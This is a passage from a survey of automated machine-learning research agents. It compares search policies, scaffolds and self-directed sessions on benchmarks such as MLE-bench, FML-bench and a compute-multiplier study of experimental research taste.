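Toledo and colleagues call the difference between validation and test scores the generalization gap. To measure its effect, they let each agent use the hidden test scores both to guide the search and to choose the final script. The medal rate rose by 9.4 points for Monte Carlo tree search, 12.4 for evolutionary search, 15 for greedy search with the new operators and 16.6 for AIDE.

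They then let the agents search by validation score as usual and used the test scores only for the final choice. This recovered the whole gain for the Monte Carlo and evolutionary agents, but only a little over 60% of it for the greedy agents. Misleading scores can therefore lead a greedy agent both to submit the wrong script and to spend hours building on one. Monte Carlo tree search rates a branch by its average score, so a single lucky score counts for less, which may explain why it lost least.

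The advantage did not last in longer runs. Over 90 hours, AIDE levelled off while both agents with the new operators kept improving past the first day. The Monte Carlo agent began to decline after about 50 hours, and the greedy agent peaked at roughly 53% before declining too. Toledo and colleagues blamed overfitting, but later experiments by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, which used hidden, consistent scoring, suggest that unreliable evaluation was a large part of the problem.

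### Six agents with the same model

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *FML-bench*, using a newer model, GPT-5.4, for every agent. They ran six agents three times on each of 18 tasks, 324 runs in all. In each task, the agent starts with a working program for a machine-learning research problem, such as training a classifier under a privacy guarantee or making a language model forget certain facts, and tries to improve it. Each run allowed 100 steps, where a step is one execution of the validation command. Thinking between steps did not count against the limit.

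All six agents used the same code editor and software for running experiments, so they differed only in how they decided what to try next. Zou and colleagues removed parts of some agents, including literature search, to make them match in this way, so the original systems might do better.

The main score is an agent's improvement over the starting program, divided by the metric's full range. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70%, for example, scores 0.10, and a result worse than the starting program's scores zero. An agent's win rate is the share of its task-by-task comparisons with other agents in which it had the better test result. The table includes a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, which Zou and colleagues designed after seeing the results of the other six.

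| Agent | How it searches | Mean improvement | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy at first, then several branches | 0.208 | 58.6% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, best script first | 0.193 | 56.2% |
| Autoresearch | Greedy, with one current version | 0.192 | 56.2% |
| AIDE | Greedy tree search | 0.178 | 49.4% |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary, with several populations | 0.151 | 52.8% |
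| The AI Scientist v1 | A list of ideas, each pursued separately | 0.132 | 40.4% |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 28.4% |

Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has the simplest policy. It keeps a change if the validation score improves and discards it otherwise. The AI Scientist v2 works through four stages, from a basic implementation to final refinements, and has the language model keep a journal of what succeeded and failed. The two systems scored almost the same.

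The AI Scientist v2 and Autoresearch remain tied when three of the 18 tasks are excluded, with mean improvements of 0.161 and 0.162 respectively. Those three tasks have no natural worst score, so their improvements are on a different scale from the others, and one of them has by far the largest values in the data.

AIRA, the agent from Toledo and colleagues' study, had a low mean largely because of two tasks, one on privacy and one on learning new classes without forgetting old ones. These tasks account for about two-thirds of the gap between its mean and that of The AI Scientist v2, and four-fifths of the gap with Autoresearch. But AIRA also had the lowest win rate, which a few large differences cannot distort.

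The budget may explain why this result differs from the one on MLE-bench Lite, where the same search policy came first. If each expansion creates five versions, as in Toledo and colleagues' setup, 100 steps allow only about 20 expansions. AIRA also made a larger share of its gains in the second half of its runs than any of the other five original agents, so it might have caught up if given more time.

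Using more tokens was not associated with better results. The AI Scientist v1 used the most, about 2.3 million per run, and tied for last place. OpenEvolve used the fewest, 0.9 million, and came fourth of the original six. Across all 324 runs, the rank correlation between tokens and improvement was −0.005. This calculation pools tasks where agents typically gained 0.01 with one where they gained about 0.9, so it could mask a modest effect of token use within each task.

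### When greedy search stalls

Autoresearch did very well on some tasks and badly on others. It improved the score on the privacy task by 0.575, the best result of the six. On a task about learning image features without labels, it gained only 0.003, while The AI Scientist v2 gained 0.113.

Zou and colleagues attribute this to how common improvements are. If many small edits raise the score, an agent that accepts each one improves quickly, and exploring other branches wastes time. If most edits fail, and progress requires a different approach that may score worse at first, an agent that rejects every edit that lowers the score gets stuck.

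They measured this with what they call opportunity density. Over all the attempts in a run that beat the starting program,

opportunity density = sum of improvements / sum of relative distances

An attempt's relative distance is the distance between its code and the starting program, divided by the greatest such distance in the run. A separate neural network turns each version of the code into a list of numbers so that the distances can reflect changes in structure as well as wording. Density is high when small changes to the code bring large gains.

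On the nine tasks with the highest density, Autoresearch ranked first of the seven agents, with a mean improvement of 0.349. On the other nine tasks it ranked sixth, with 0.035, compared with 0.067 for The AI Scientist v2 and 0.062 for OpenEvolve.

The pattern fits the explanation, but the measure of density is partly circular. Zou and colleagues calculated it from the agents' own runs, so a task on which the agents happened to do well tends to count as dense. This also means that nobody could have used density to choose a search policy before the runs.

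AdaptiveSearch is a better test because its switch depends on progress during the run. It works the same way as Autoresearch until 50 steps have passed with a total improvement of 0.025 or less. It then starts up to three branches from its best versions so far and alternates between them. Each branch must begin with a different kind of method, not just different settings. On the nine low-density tasks, its mean score was 0.071, twice that of Autoresearch. On the high-density tasks it scored 0.345, about the same as Autoresearch, as one would expect if it seldom switched there.

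AdaptiveSearch's overall lead of 0.015 over The AI Scientist v2 is small, given three runs per task and large differences between runs. It also had an advantage the other agents lacked, because after the switch it steers its branches partly by how far the code has moved, relative to the greatest distance any agent reached on the same task in the 324 earlier runs. The switch also changes the instructions to the model, so some of the gain may come from better prompts. The result only weakly supports switching to a broader search when progress stops.

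### Does variety help?

Zou and colleagues found almost no relation between the variety of an agent's attempts and its results, even though trying very different ideas should improve the chances of an agent that cannot predict which will work. They grouped the versions of the code in each run by similarity and divided the number of groups by the number of valid attempts. The rank correlation between this ratio and improvement was 0.012. Agents did slightly better when they moved further from the starting program (correlation 0.115) and slightly worse when their changes scattered in many directions (−0.140).

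*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (2025) analyzed 11,000 agent runs on MLE-bench and came to the opposite conclusion. Agents whose initial ideas included a wider range of model designs tended to do better. Performance also fell in an experiment where a change to the prompt made the ideas more alike. This suggests that the correlation doesn't arise only because stronger language models both produce more varied ideas and write better code.

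Both results can be right, because the tasks and the measures differ. On MLE-bench, an agent starts from nothing, and its choice of model design matters a great deal. Some designs will also fail because the agent cannot get them to run, so varied drafts make it more likely that at least one will work. On FML-bench, an agent starts with a program that already works and can edit only certain files. Only a few kinds of changes may be promising there, and a measure that counts groups of similar code counts useless groups the same as useful ones.

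FML-bench also used a single language model, which probably narrowed the range of ideas. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compared several systems for proposing research ideas and found that The AI Scientist with GPT-5.4 produced the least original ones. The experiment on MLE-bench shows that reducing variety does harm, but not that increasing it beyond an agent's normal level would help.

### What the more elaborate systems add

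Several strong systems do use elaborate search. *ML-Master* (Liu, Cai et al., 2025) combines Monte Carlo tree search with three parallel workers and a selective memory. It uses the same UCT formula as above but with a different reward. A script that fails scores −1. A working script gets one point for beating the best score so far, one for fixing a bug in its parent, and one for completing a round of improvements. The search abandons a script after repeated changes fail to improve it. The memory holds findings from the previous step and from parallel branches at the same depth, which the scaffold inserts into the model's thinking instead of its instructions.

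Running on DeepSeek R1 for 12 hours per competition, ML-Master won medals in 29.3% of MLE-bench's 75 competitions. AIDE won medals in 14.7% with the same model. On the medium-complexity competitions, ML-Master won medals in 20.2% and AIDE in 7.9%.

Those figures favour ML-Master, but Liu and colleagues ran AIDE with R1 only once. In that run, AIDE won medals in six of the 22 low-complexity competitions (27.3%). Toledo and colleagues, who also used R1, measured 39.8% for AIDE on their 22 low-complexity tasks, with a faster GPU and many more runs. ML-Master's 48.5% looks less remarkable beside that figure, and it is close to the 47.7% that Toledo and colleagues measured for their own Monte Carlo agent. Because ML-Master changed the search policy, the memory and the number of workers at once, the tree search's contribution cannot be isolated from its results.

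*MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) adapts tree search to account for how long experiments take. Standard tree search would rank a script that trains for ten hours above one that trains for one hour if it scored 0.1% higher. MARS calculates each script's reward by multiplying its rescaled score by (training time / time limit)^w, where w is a penalty weight. A negative w favours faster scripts. With w = −0.07, for example, a one-hour script gets about 10% more reward than a four-hour script with the same score. Compute time saved on one attempt can then be used for another.

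MARS also has the language model compare each new solution with the best one so far, work out which change caused the difference, and write down a lesson. Of the lessons the agent later used, 63% came from a different branch of the tree. Chen and colleagues report that MARS outperformed other open-source systems on MLE-bench under comparable conditions, and that tests removing its parts one by one supported keeping each one.

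Much of what ML-Master and MARS add to AIDE is information from other branches of the search. Their tree search selects where to work next, but the model must reason about the results from those other branches to decide what to write. The success of such systems is therefore not evidence for search alone.

### AlphaEvolve and plain sampling

The best-known results of evolutionary program search come from AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. AlphaEvolve keeps several populations of programs and uses language models to alter them. Its programs improved the known bounds for several mathematical problems, such as fitting 26 circles into a square without overlap so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A program outputs the circles' positions and sizes, and a checker computes the sum within moments, so a search can make hundreds of attempts.

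These discoveries show that the whole system works, but not that it needs evolution. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares this kind of search with two much simpler methods. One is repeated sampling. In the other, sequential sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, sees a random selection of those that ran without errors, and writes another batch. Neither method selects parent programs by score.

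AlphaEvolve is not public, so Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same type. They gave each method the same prompts, language models from the same family, and $20 per problem. Across nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six, and repeated sampling did so on four. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have affected these results. But across ten difficult optimisation problems with 50 programs each, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

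Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine problems, probably with a much smaller budget. It fell far short on another, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. A larger budget, expert hints or a better search policy could each explain AlphaEvolve's lead.

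Hints in the prompt matter. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes advice such as placing larger circles near the centre. It found its best published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. How a person sets up the problem can matter even more. For one inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three other methods improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods they tested reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

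Evolution may outperform simpler methods only with bigger budgets, though Gideoni and colleagues doubt it. They cite later work on open mathematical theorems in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

The last comparison uses machine learning tasks, where attempts are slow. On ten Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench, with 24 hours and one GPU each, repeated sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE on six, and both won five medals. Ten competitions are too few to rank AIDE against sequential sampling, but the results suggest that much of AIDE's advantage over independent attempts comes from letting the model see earlier scripts, and that always picking the best script matters less.

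## Agents that direct their own search in one session

AIDE and many of its successors use the language model only to write scripts, and the scaffold does everything else. Newer models have had extensive training in using a computer directly. They can open files, edit them, run commands and read the output repeatedly in one session, so they no longer need a scaffold to carry out their experiments, and they may not need one to choose which experiments to run.

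Brilliantov and colleagues measured how much difference this makes by starting with a model that could only write text and changing the setup step by step, ending with Malena, in which the model runs the whole search itself. Each comparison used the same language model, GPU (one A100) and time limit throughout. Most of the experiments used GLM 5.2 on 29 MLE-bench competitions, mostly of medium difficulty.

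### Returning a script or working on the machine

In the simplest setup, called Chat, the model can only write text, so the scaffold summarises the data for it, runs its script and returns any error message. The exchange ends with the first valid submission or after six hours.

In the next setup, Oneshot, the model gets a working directory and tools for editing files and running commands. It can inspect the data, test an idea on a small sample and fix errors as they appear. It then does one full training run and saves its script, its submission, a validation score and a description of the design.

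Moving from Chat to Oneshot had the largest effect in the study. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 improved greatly, and even Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, did better. Part of the gain comes from search rather than better reasoning, because a Oneshot agent can run many low-compute trials before its full training run, which Chat doesn't allow.

The benefit seems to depend on how much training a model has had with tools. The preview releases of the DeepSeek V4 models did about equally well in both setups. The final releases, which had similar base models but much more training as coding agents, did clearly better with Oneshot. Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize that such training teaches a model to do what scaffolds used to do, such as recovering from a failed step or deciding what to try next. They did not train any models themselves to test this.

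### Fixed search rules against one long session

Oneshot attempts can also be the steps of a longer search. Brilliantov and colleagues ran 24-hour searches under four rules. Chain builds on the latest attempt, Greedy builds on the one with the best validation score, and Best-of-N starts from scratch every time. UCB1 uses a formula related to the UCT formula from tree search.

They compared these searches with Malena's single 24-hour session, in which the model can train and submit any number of solutions. The table gives the results as percentiles of the human leaderboard. The medal rates for the four rules are calculated from their reported differences from Malena's rate.

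| Search | Attempt submitted | Best attempt made | Selection gap | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 | 47.5% |
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 | 51.7% |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 | 52.8% |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 | 52.8% |
| Malena | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 | 59.4% |

Submission quality did not differ significantly among the four rules. The largest difference, between UCB1 and Best-of-N, was 2.71 percentile points (95% confidence interval −1.44 to 6.60). That interval includes advantages large enough to be useful, so the choice of rule may still matter.

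The near-tie also reflects two effects that roughly cancel out. Best-of-N found solutions about four points better than Chain's, but it lost all of that advantage when it had to pick one, probably because each independent attempt designs its own validation split.

Brilliantov and colleagues gave independent attempts a common starting program with a carefully built validation split, to make their scores easier to compare. In 12-hour searches, this cut the selection gap from 5.4 points to 2.0, but it lowered the best attempt's score from 68.0 to 63.3, and the submitted attempt was no better. Hiding a fixed validation set from the agent made no clear difference, although it had greatly helped Hambardzumyan and colleagues' system.

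Malena's medal rate was 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points higher than those of the four rules, though its lead over UCB1 and Greedy was only just outside the margin of error. Its lead in percentile was clear only against Best-of-N and Chain. Almost all of its five-point percentile lead over Best-of-N came from choosing better among its attempts, since the best attempts the two made were about equally good (71.2 and 71.0).

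Malena's advantage also depends on three tools that its scaffold adds to the usual ones: one for registering submissions, one for checking the hardware and the time left, and one for running jobs in the background. Without the last two, its medal rate fell to 50.6%, slightly below UCB1 and Greedy. Removing only the background-job tool did no harm, so the rate probably fell because the agent could not keep track of time. The attempts in the four fixed-rule searches did not have these tools, but adding them to single Oneshot attempts made little difference.

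### Adding more to the session

Many scaffolds use several agents at once, so Brilliantov and colleagues added multi-agent features to Malena on 14 of the harder competitions. As described earlier, running three parallel sessions improved the best attempt more than the submitted one. Letting the three sessions message each other gave a medal rate of 33.3%, far below the 55.7% for a single session. Encouraging one session to delegate work to subagents gave 45.2%, a drop within the margin of error. The parallel sessions had to share a GPU and might have done better with one each.

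Other additions did not help either. Automatic time reminders at four points in the run lowered the medal rate on the 29 competitions from 59.4% to 48.9%, although the agent benefits from being able to check the time itself. A set of written strategy guides, including one on when to abandon a stalled approach, made no detectable difference in shorter tests on the 14 harder competitions.

Some scaffolds exist mainly to manage memory, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. GLM 5.2 can take in about a million tokens. When Brilliantov and colleagues limited it to 64,000, the software had to replace the session's history with a summary 9.5 times per run on average, losing about three-quarters of the text each time. The medal rate on ten competitions fell from 57.5% to 50.0%, a difference within the margin of error for 40 runs per setting. The restricted runs that won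 a medal typically did so after several summaries.

### The same test on published scaffolds

Simple versions of search rules might fail where a carefully developed system would succeed. Brilliantov and colleagues therefore also ran four published scaffolds on 30 competitions, with the same hardware, time limit and language models as Malena.

MLEvolve uses tree search and calls the model for one piece of text at a time. In Arbor, a coordinating agent keeps a tree of ideas and sends other agents to test them. AiScientist (unrelated to The AI Scientist) lets the model choose each step but stores its progress in files and starts new sessions for parts of the work. ScienceFlow works in long sessions and can return to saved versions of its files. The table gives the medal rates, with a dash for combinations that were not run.

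| Language model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | – | 20.0% | 22.2% | – |

With GLM 5.2, Malena was clearly ahead of every other system. With Kimi K3, it tied with Arbor on medals. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor and AiScientist had slightly higher rates than Malena, but the differences were within the margin of error. The results support the claim that a plain session is no worse than these scaffolds when the model is strong, but not that it is always better. The margins of error reflect only variation between repeated runs, usually three or four per competition, and a different set of competitions might have changed the order.

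Gemma 4 is the exception. Its medal rates with MLEvolve and Malena were too close to tell apart, but its average percentile was 42.9 with MLEvolve and 32.4 with Malena, a difference well outside the margin of error. A weaker model apparently still benefits when a scaffold organises its work.

The comparison with MLEvolve can't isolate the value of tree search, because MLEvolve also calls the model in the Chat style, which was a large handicap in the earlier experiments. With Kimi K3, 63.3% of MLEvolve's runs and 65.6% of Malena's included at least one attempt good enough for a medal, so most of the ten-point difference in their actual medal rates comes from which attempts they submitted.

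Malena's session uses many tokens because each new step resends the whole history to the model. Brilliantov and colleagues estimated that AiScientist's tokens cost about $2 per run with GLM 5.2, compared with $12 for Malena's.

### Possible bias in the comparison

Brilliantov and colleagues built Malena and studied its design on 29 of the same 30 competitions, so they may have tuned it better than its rivals. To limit any such advantage, they fixed bugs that stopped MLEvolve and ScienceFlow from working with GLM 5.2. They also tried a longer time limit per experiment for Arbor and fewer parallel workers for ScienceFlow, but neither change made a reliable difference.

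ScienceFlow did much worse in the rerun than its developers' results would suggest, for reasons that remain unclear. The medal rates they report would imply about 71% on a typical set of 30 competitions with this mix of difficulty. In the rerun, its medal rate was 34.4% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the final release of a model whose preview version the developers had used. They had allowed up to two GPUs per run, but they estimate a medal rate of 63.6% across all 75 competitions with one GPU, so hardware explains only part of the difference. The 30 competitions may be unusually hard for their level, or ScienceFlow may have run below its potential, so its low scores are weak evidence against its design.

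The models may also have memorised Kaggle solutions. Since every system used the same models, this would not obviously favour Malena, but it would make search look less necessary than it is on a new problem. Brilliantov and colleagues compared Malena's code with 1,350 real solutions and flagged no suspicious overlap in nearly 925,000 pairs. This makes copying unlikely, but code comparison would not detect new code based on a memorised winning approach.

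They also tested three of the systems on 40 tasks from NatureBench, which asks an agent to beat the main result of a paper from a Nature-family journal on the paper's own test. A model may have read the papers, which date from about 2022 to 2025, but it cannot succeed by reproducing them. The agents had eight hours and could ask for their true score as often as they liked. Only the best score counted.

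Malena and AiScientist, in which the model directs the search, performed about equally well and beat the published result more often than MLEvolve. With GLM 5.2, Malena beat it on 21.7% of tasks, AiScientist on 17.5% and MLEvolve on 10.8%. With Kimi K3, the figures were 26.7%, 27.1% and 11.7%. MLEvolve trailed even though submitting the wrong attempt could not lower its score. However, it requested a score only 8 times in a typical run, compared with 16 for Malena and 18 for AiScientist, so it had fewer chances to record a good score.

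### What MLEvolve and ScienceFlow's developers found

*MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) and *ScienceFlow* reached a different conclusion about search structure. *MLEvolve* reported a medal rate of 65.3% on all 75 MLE-bench competitions after 12 hours, ahead of every system in its comparison. But it used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other systems' scores came from runs with other models, some much older. *ScienceFlow* has the same problem in its main comparison, which compares its 70.2% with scores that other teams obtained with other models.

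Both groups did hold the model fixed when they removed parts of their own systems. MLEvolve begins with tree search and, from halfway through the run, increasingly picks one of the three best scripts from any branch. When a branch stops improving, the scaffold shows the model that branch's recent history and, later, strong scripts from other branches as well. If the whole search stalls, the scaffold has the model combine ideas from several branches into a new starting point. Replacing all this with ordinary Monte Carlo tree search lowered the medal rate on 22 easier competitions from 81.8% to 68.2%, a difference of three medals.

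In a finer test on nine competitions, the step that shows the model its branch's history seemed to matter most. Removing it lowered the medal rate from 66.7% to 33.3%. Removing the preference for the best scripts, or the scripts from other branches, led to only one fewer medal in each case. These figures are rough because there were so few competitions, but they agree with the earlier evidence from ML-Master and MARS that much of the benefit of elaborate search comes from giving the model more to reason about.

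In ScienceFlow, the model itself decides at intervals whether to continue from its current files or restore an earlier version. In one 24-hour run on telling icebergs from ships in radar images, it abandoned a series of neural networks that had stopped improving, restored an earlier version, and trained decision trees on features the old networks had produced. This and later changes reduced the validation loss from 0.110 to 0.060. Without the option to restore earlier versions, ScienceFlow's medal rate on the 22 easier competitions fell from 80.3% to 66.7%, averaged over three runs.

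These results do not directly contradict those of Brilliantov and colleagues. Removing a part from a system designed around it can harm that system even if a simpler one never needed the part. Neither test compares the complete scaffold with a plain session.

ScienceFlow's developers made such a comparison on a different benchmark, with 12 tasks such as designing DNA sequences and ranking drug treatments by their effect on rats. All systems used the same DeepSeek model for two hours and could submit the same number of designs for scoring. On a scale where random guessing gets 0 and the best possible result gets 100, ScienceFlow scored 54.4. The four plain coding agents scored between 44.2 and 51.4, and OpenCode, the software Malena is built on, scored lowest. This is the best evidence here that a scaffold can still improve results, though each system had only one run per task and ScienceFlow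 used two workers.

### What the agent does in a 24-hour session

Brilliantov and colleagues also examined how Malena searches without a scaffold directing the search. They saved the agent's code before each long job and each submission, then used GLM 5.2 to label the machine-learning techniques in every snapshot from ten competitions.

Malena typically builds one complete pipeline early and spends the rest of the run changing parts of it. Brilliantov and colleagues liken this to hyperparameter search, in which a program tries many values of settings such as the learning rate. Malena instead tries changes to the code.

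The whale run described earlier is a clear example of an agent directing its own search. Malena's pipeline turned each photograph into a list of numbers, with similar lists for photographs of the same whale. It then matched new photographs to the most similar known ones, and a small classifier flagged whales it had not seen before. The agent kept these stages while it tried three kinds of image network, raised the image resolution, adjusted the threshold for unknown whales and combined several models.

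Individual steps can be very small. In a competition on finding the words that carry a tweet's sentiment, Malena trained a network partly on its own predictions for unlabelled tweets. It then refreshed those predictions and trained for one more pass through the data, and the validation score rose from 0.7199 to 0.7212. Scores improved on four of the five data splits, and Malena registered the new version. Because it had made both changes at once, it could not tell which had helped.

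The agent also writes its own search programs. To grade eye disease from photographs, it trained several networks at different resolutions and in successive rounds, then wrote code to test up to 324 ways of combining them and kept the one with the best validation score. Counting Malena's attempts would miss this search because it ran in a single script and needed no new training.

Malena starts a run with a mixture of work on the data, the network and the training method, then moves towards combining and selecting models near the end. AiScientist shows a weaker form of this shift, while MLEvolve's mixture hardly changes after the first tenth of the run. Malena also used relatively many techniques that few other runs had tried, so it did more than repeat the standard approach. However, rare techniques are not necessarily useful, and one of the models under study produced the labels.

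### Has the search moved inside the model?

One explanation for these results is that reasoning has replaced search, because a strong model can work out a good solution without trying many. Another is that the model now carries out the search that scaffolds used to organise.

If reasoning had replaced search, a session should need few attempts and gain little from more time. Malena's runs contain dozens of changes. With a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, its best score kept improving as Brilliantov and colleagues extended the time limit. With GLM 5.2, most of the progress came in the first five to ten hours. After that, the score mostly stayed flat and occasionally jumped when a new attempt beat all earlier ones, as expected from a search in which most attempts fail.

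The evidence fits the second explanation better. An external search rule has no measurable benefit once a strong model can make the same decisions itself, but a scaffold still helps Gemma 4, which is less able to make those decisions. Malena also plans its search around the time available. When the prompts differed only in the stated time limit, its results at the same hour differed, which suggests that it explored for longer when it expected more time.

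A model that directs its own search could still try changes more or less at random rather than reason about them. ScienceFlow's developers tested this by returning to seven points in one run where the model had chosen its next step. At each point, the model could keep its current files or restore an earlier version, and either continue the same approach or change direction. The developers recreated the exact situation and tried each of the four combinations three times, with four hours for each trial.

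The model's original choice had the best average result, or tied for it, at five of the seven points. If there were no ties, random choices would be best at about two of the seven. One of the two apparent mistakes had led to a better result in the original run, but only after more than five hours. Seven decisions from one competition are a small sample, but they are more direct evidence than the explanations a model writes in its notes, because each choice is compared with what would have happened otherwise.

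A model can also learn to search from examples. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a small model, Agents-A1, whose training included records of stronger models solving Kaggle-style problems. In those records, the solutions form a tree much like MLEvolve's, but the stronger models move through it by calling tools. They can start a new branch, edit an old script, look up earlier results, mark a suspicious score as unreliable or change their current answer.

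On the 22 easier MLE-bench competitions, with 12 hours for each, the trained model had a medal rate of 43.9%, compared with 24.2% for the original model and 72.7% for the much larger GPT-5.5. The experiment varied the model and its training but not the search structure, so it doesn't show whether the tree was useful. The training also covered programming, scientific problems and general tool use, so the improvement may come as much from better code as from better search.

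## How much compute stronger models need to reach the same score

A medal rate measures how far an agent gets in a fixed time, so it cannot show whether a stronger model wastes fewer experiments than a weaker one or just writes better code. Jaffe and Sherburn use a compute multiplier that separates the two, because the same programmer carries out every model's experiments. They call the skill it measures experimental research taste. *TastyBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Parv Mahajan and colleagues, had already described research taste as a "compute efficiency multiplier", on the grounds that a model that picks the right experiment learns more from less compute.

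### Separating the choice of experiments from the coding

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks, on subjects such as choosing text to train a language model on, fine-tuning an existing model and modelling human preferences. The only task they have published is a similar one that they did not use. In it, the agent selects 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is that model's average error in predicting high-quality text, with each language weighted equally. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so an equal split would repeat the Zulu text more than four times. Whoever designs the experiments has to decide whether this repetition is worthwhile, and whether filtering out menus and spam matters more.

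The model under test, called the Researcher, describes one experiment at a time in words. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out and reports the validation score but not the test score. It may not interpret the results or suggest what to try next. An automatic monitor rejects any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The Researcher can watch the training curves and cancel an experiment that is going badly. It must keep working until its 40 GPU-hours run out or it reaches the time limit.

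Twenty-four human experts did the same job with the same Coder and budgets, but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This baseline is demanding because, with an average of three experts per task, it is roughly the best of three attempts, while a model's figure is the average of six runs per task.

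### From score curves to a multiplier

Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score. They count the weaker run's whole GPU time budget and the GPU time the stronger run took to first reach that score. The compute multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's. Suppose both have 40 hours, and the best expert finishes at 1.0, on a scale where a naive solution scores 0. If the model passes 1.0 after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes at 0.7, which the expert reached after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The overall figure is a geometric mean, first over the runs on each task and then over tasks, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

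Counting the weaker run's whole budget can raise the multiplier. If the expert in the example had reached 1.0 after 30 hours and found nothing better in the last ten, comparing when each run reached that score would give a multiplier of 1.5 instead of 2. This probably doesn't explain the main result. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the calculation as if every run had stopped earlier, and the multiplier of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for every cut-off from 10 hours upwards.

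Direct comparison with the experts also works badly for models far from their level. All runs that finish below the experts' first scored submission get the same multiplier, however poor they are. A run that passes the experts' final score gets no credit for how far beyond it goes. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three references, GPT-4, the experts and Claude Opus 5.0, and compare each model with the one closest to it in release date. (They treat the experts as if they had been released with Opus 4.8.)

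A model that can be compared with two references gives the conversion rate between them. Suppose one model has a multiplier of 1.2 against the experts and 0.5 against the best runs of Opus 5.0. Those runs are then 1.2/0.5 = 2.4 times as efficient as the experts. A newer model with a multiplier of 0.9 against Opus 5.0 would therefore have a multiplier of 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16 against the experts. The actual conversion rate varies up to ninefold between tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn estimate it separately for each task. Figures for the newest models depend on this conversion as well as on the experts' results.

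### Efficiency has grown much faster than final scores

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. GPT-4 had a compute multiplier of 0.03. Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the GPU time of the best expert. Claude Fable 5.1 (1.72) and GPT-6 Astra (1.60) also beat the experts, but their confidence intervals include 1. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, and leaving that task out for everyone barely changed their results.

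Until December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). A statistical test put the change at the release of GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, though a release soon before or after could also mark it.

Growth in final scores did not accelerate in the same way. The score after the full 40 hours, measured on the scale from the naive solution to the best expert, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30, while the final score rose only from 0.70 to 1.14.

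The two measures can differ this much because progress within a run slows down. In a hypothetical example, an expert's score rises by 0.13 each time the GPU time doubles, from 0.74 after 10 hours to 0.87 after 20 and 1.00 after 40. A model that works twice as fast reaches 1.00 after 20 hours and 1.13 after 40. Its compute multiplier is 2, but its final score is only 13% higher. A model four times as fast as the expert would reach 1.26 after 40 hours. Opus 5.5's measured results are close to what this curve predicts.

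On such a curve, a faster-growing multiplier should still accelerate final scores somewhat. If the multiplier doubles almost five times as often, scores also rise by 0.13 almost five times as often. But each rise is a smaller percentage of an already higher score, so percentage growth might only double, which would be hard to detect with eight tasks. The test for a change in the growth of final scores also put the change at December 11, 2025, but the result was not significant (p = 0.12). The data therefore show that any acceleration in final scores was much smaller than for compute, but not that final scores kept growing at a constant rate.

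Someone who pays for GPU time and needs a fixed result benefits from the full 2.3-fold saving. If the goal is instead the best result from a fixed 40 hours, the relevant measure is the solution's improvement over the naive one, which is 14% larger than the expert's.

### Efficient models do not always run fewer experiments

The experiment counts do not support a general rule that stronger models need fewer experiments. The table shows averages per agent run. The final score is relative to the experts, whose row covers only the best attempt on each task.

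| Researcher | Experiments proposed | Rejected by the monitor | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.8 | 15.7 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 44.0 | 2.4 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
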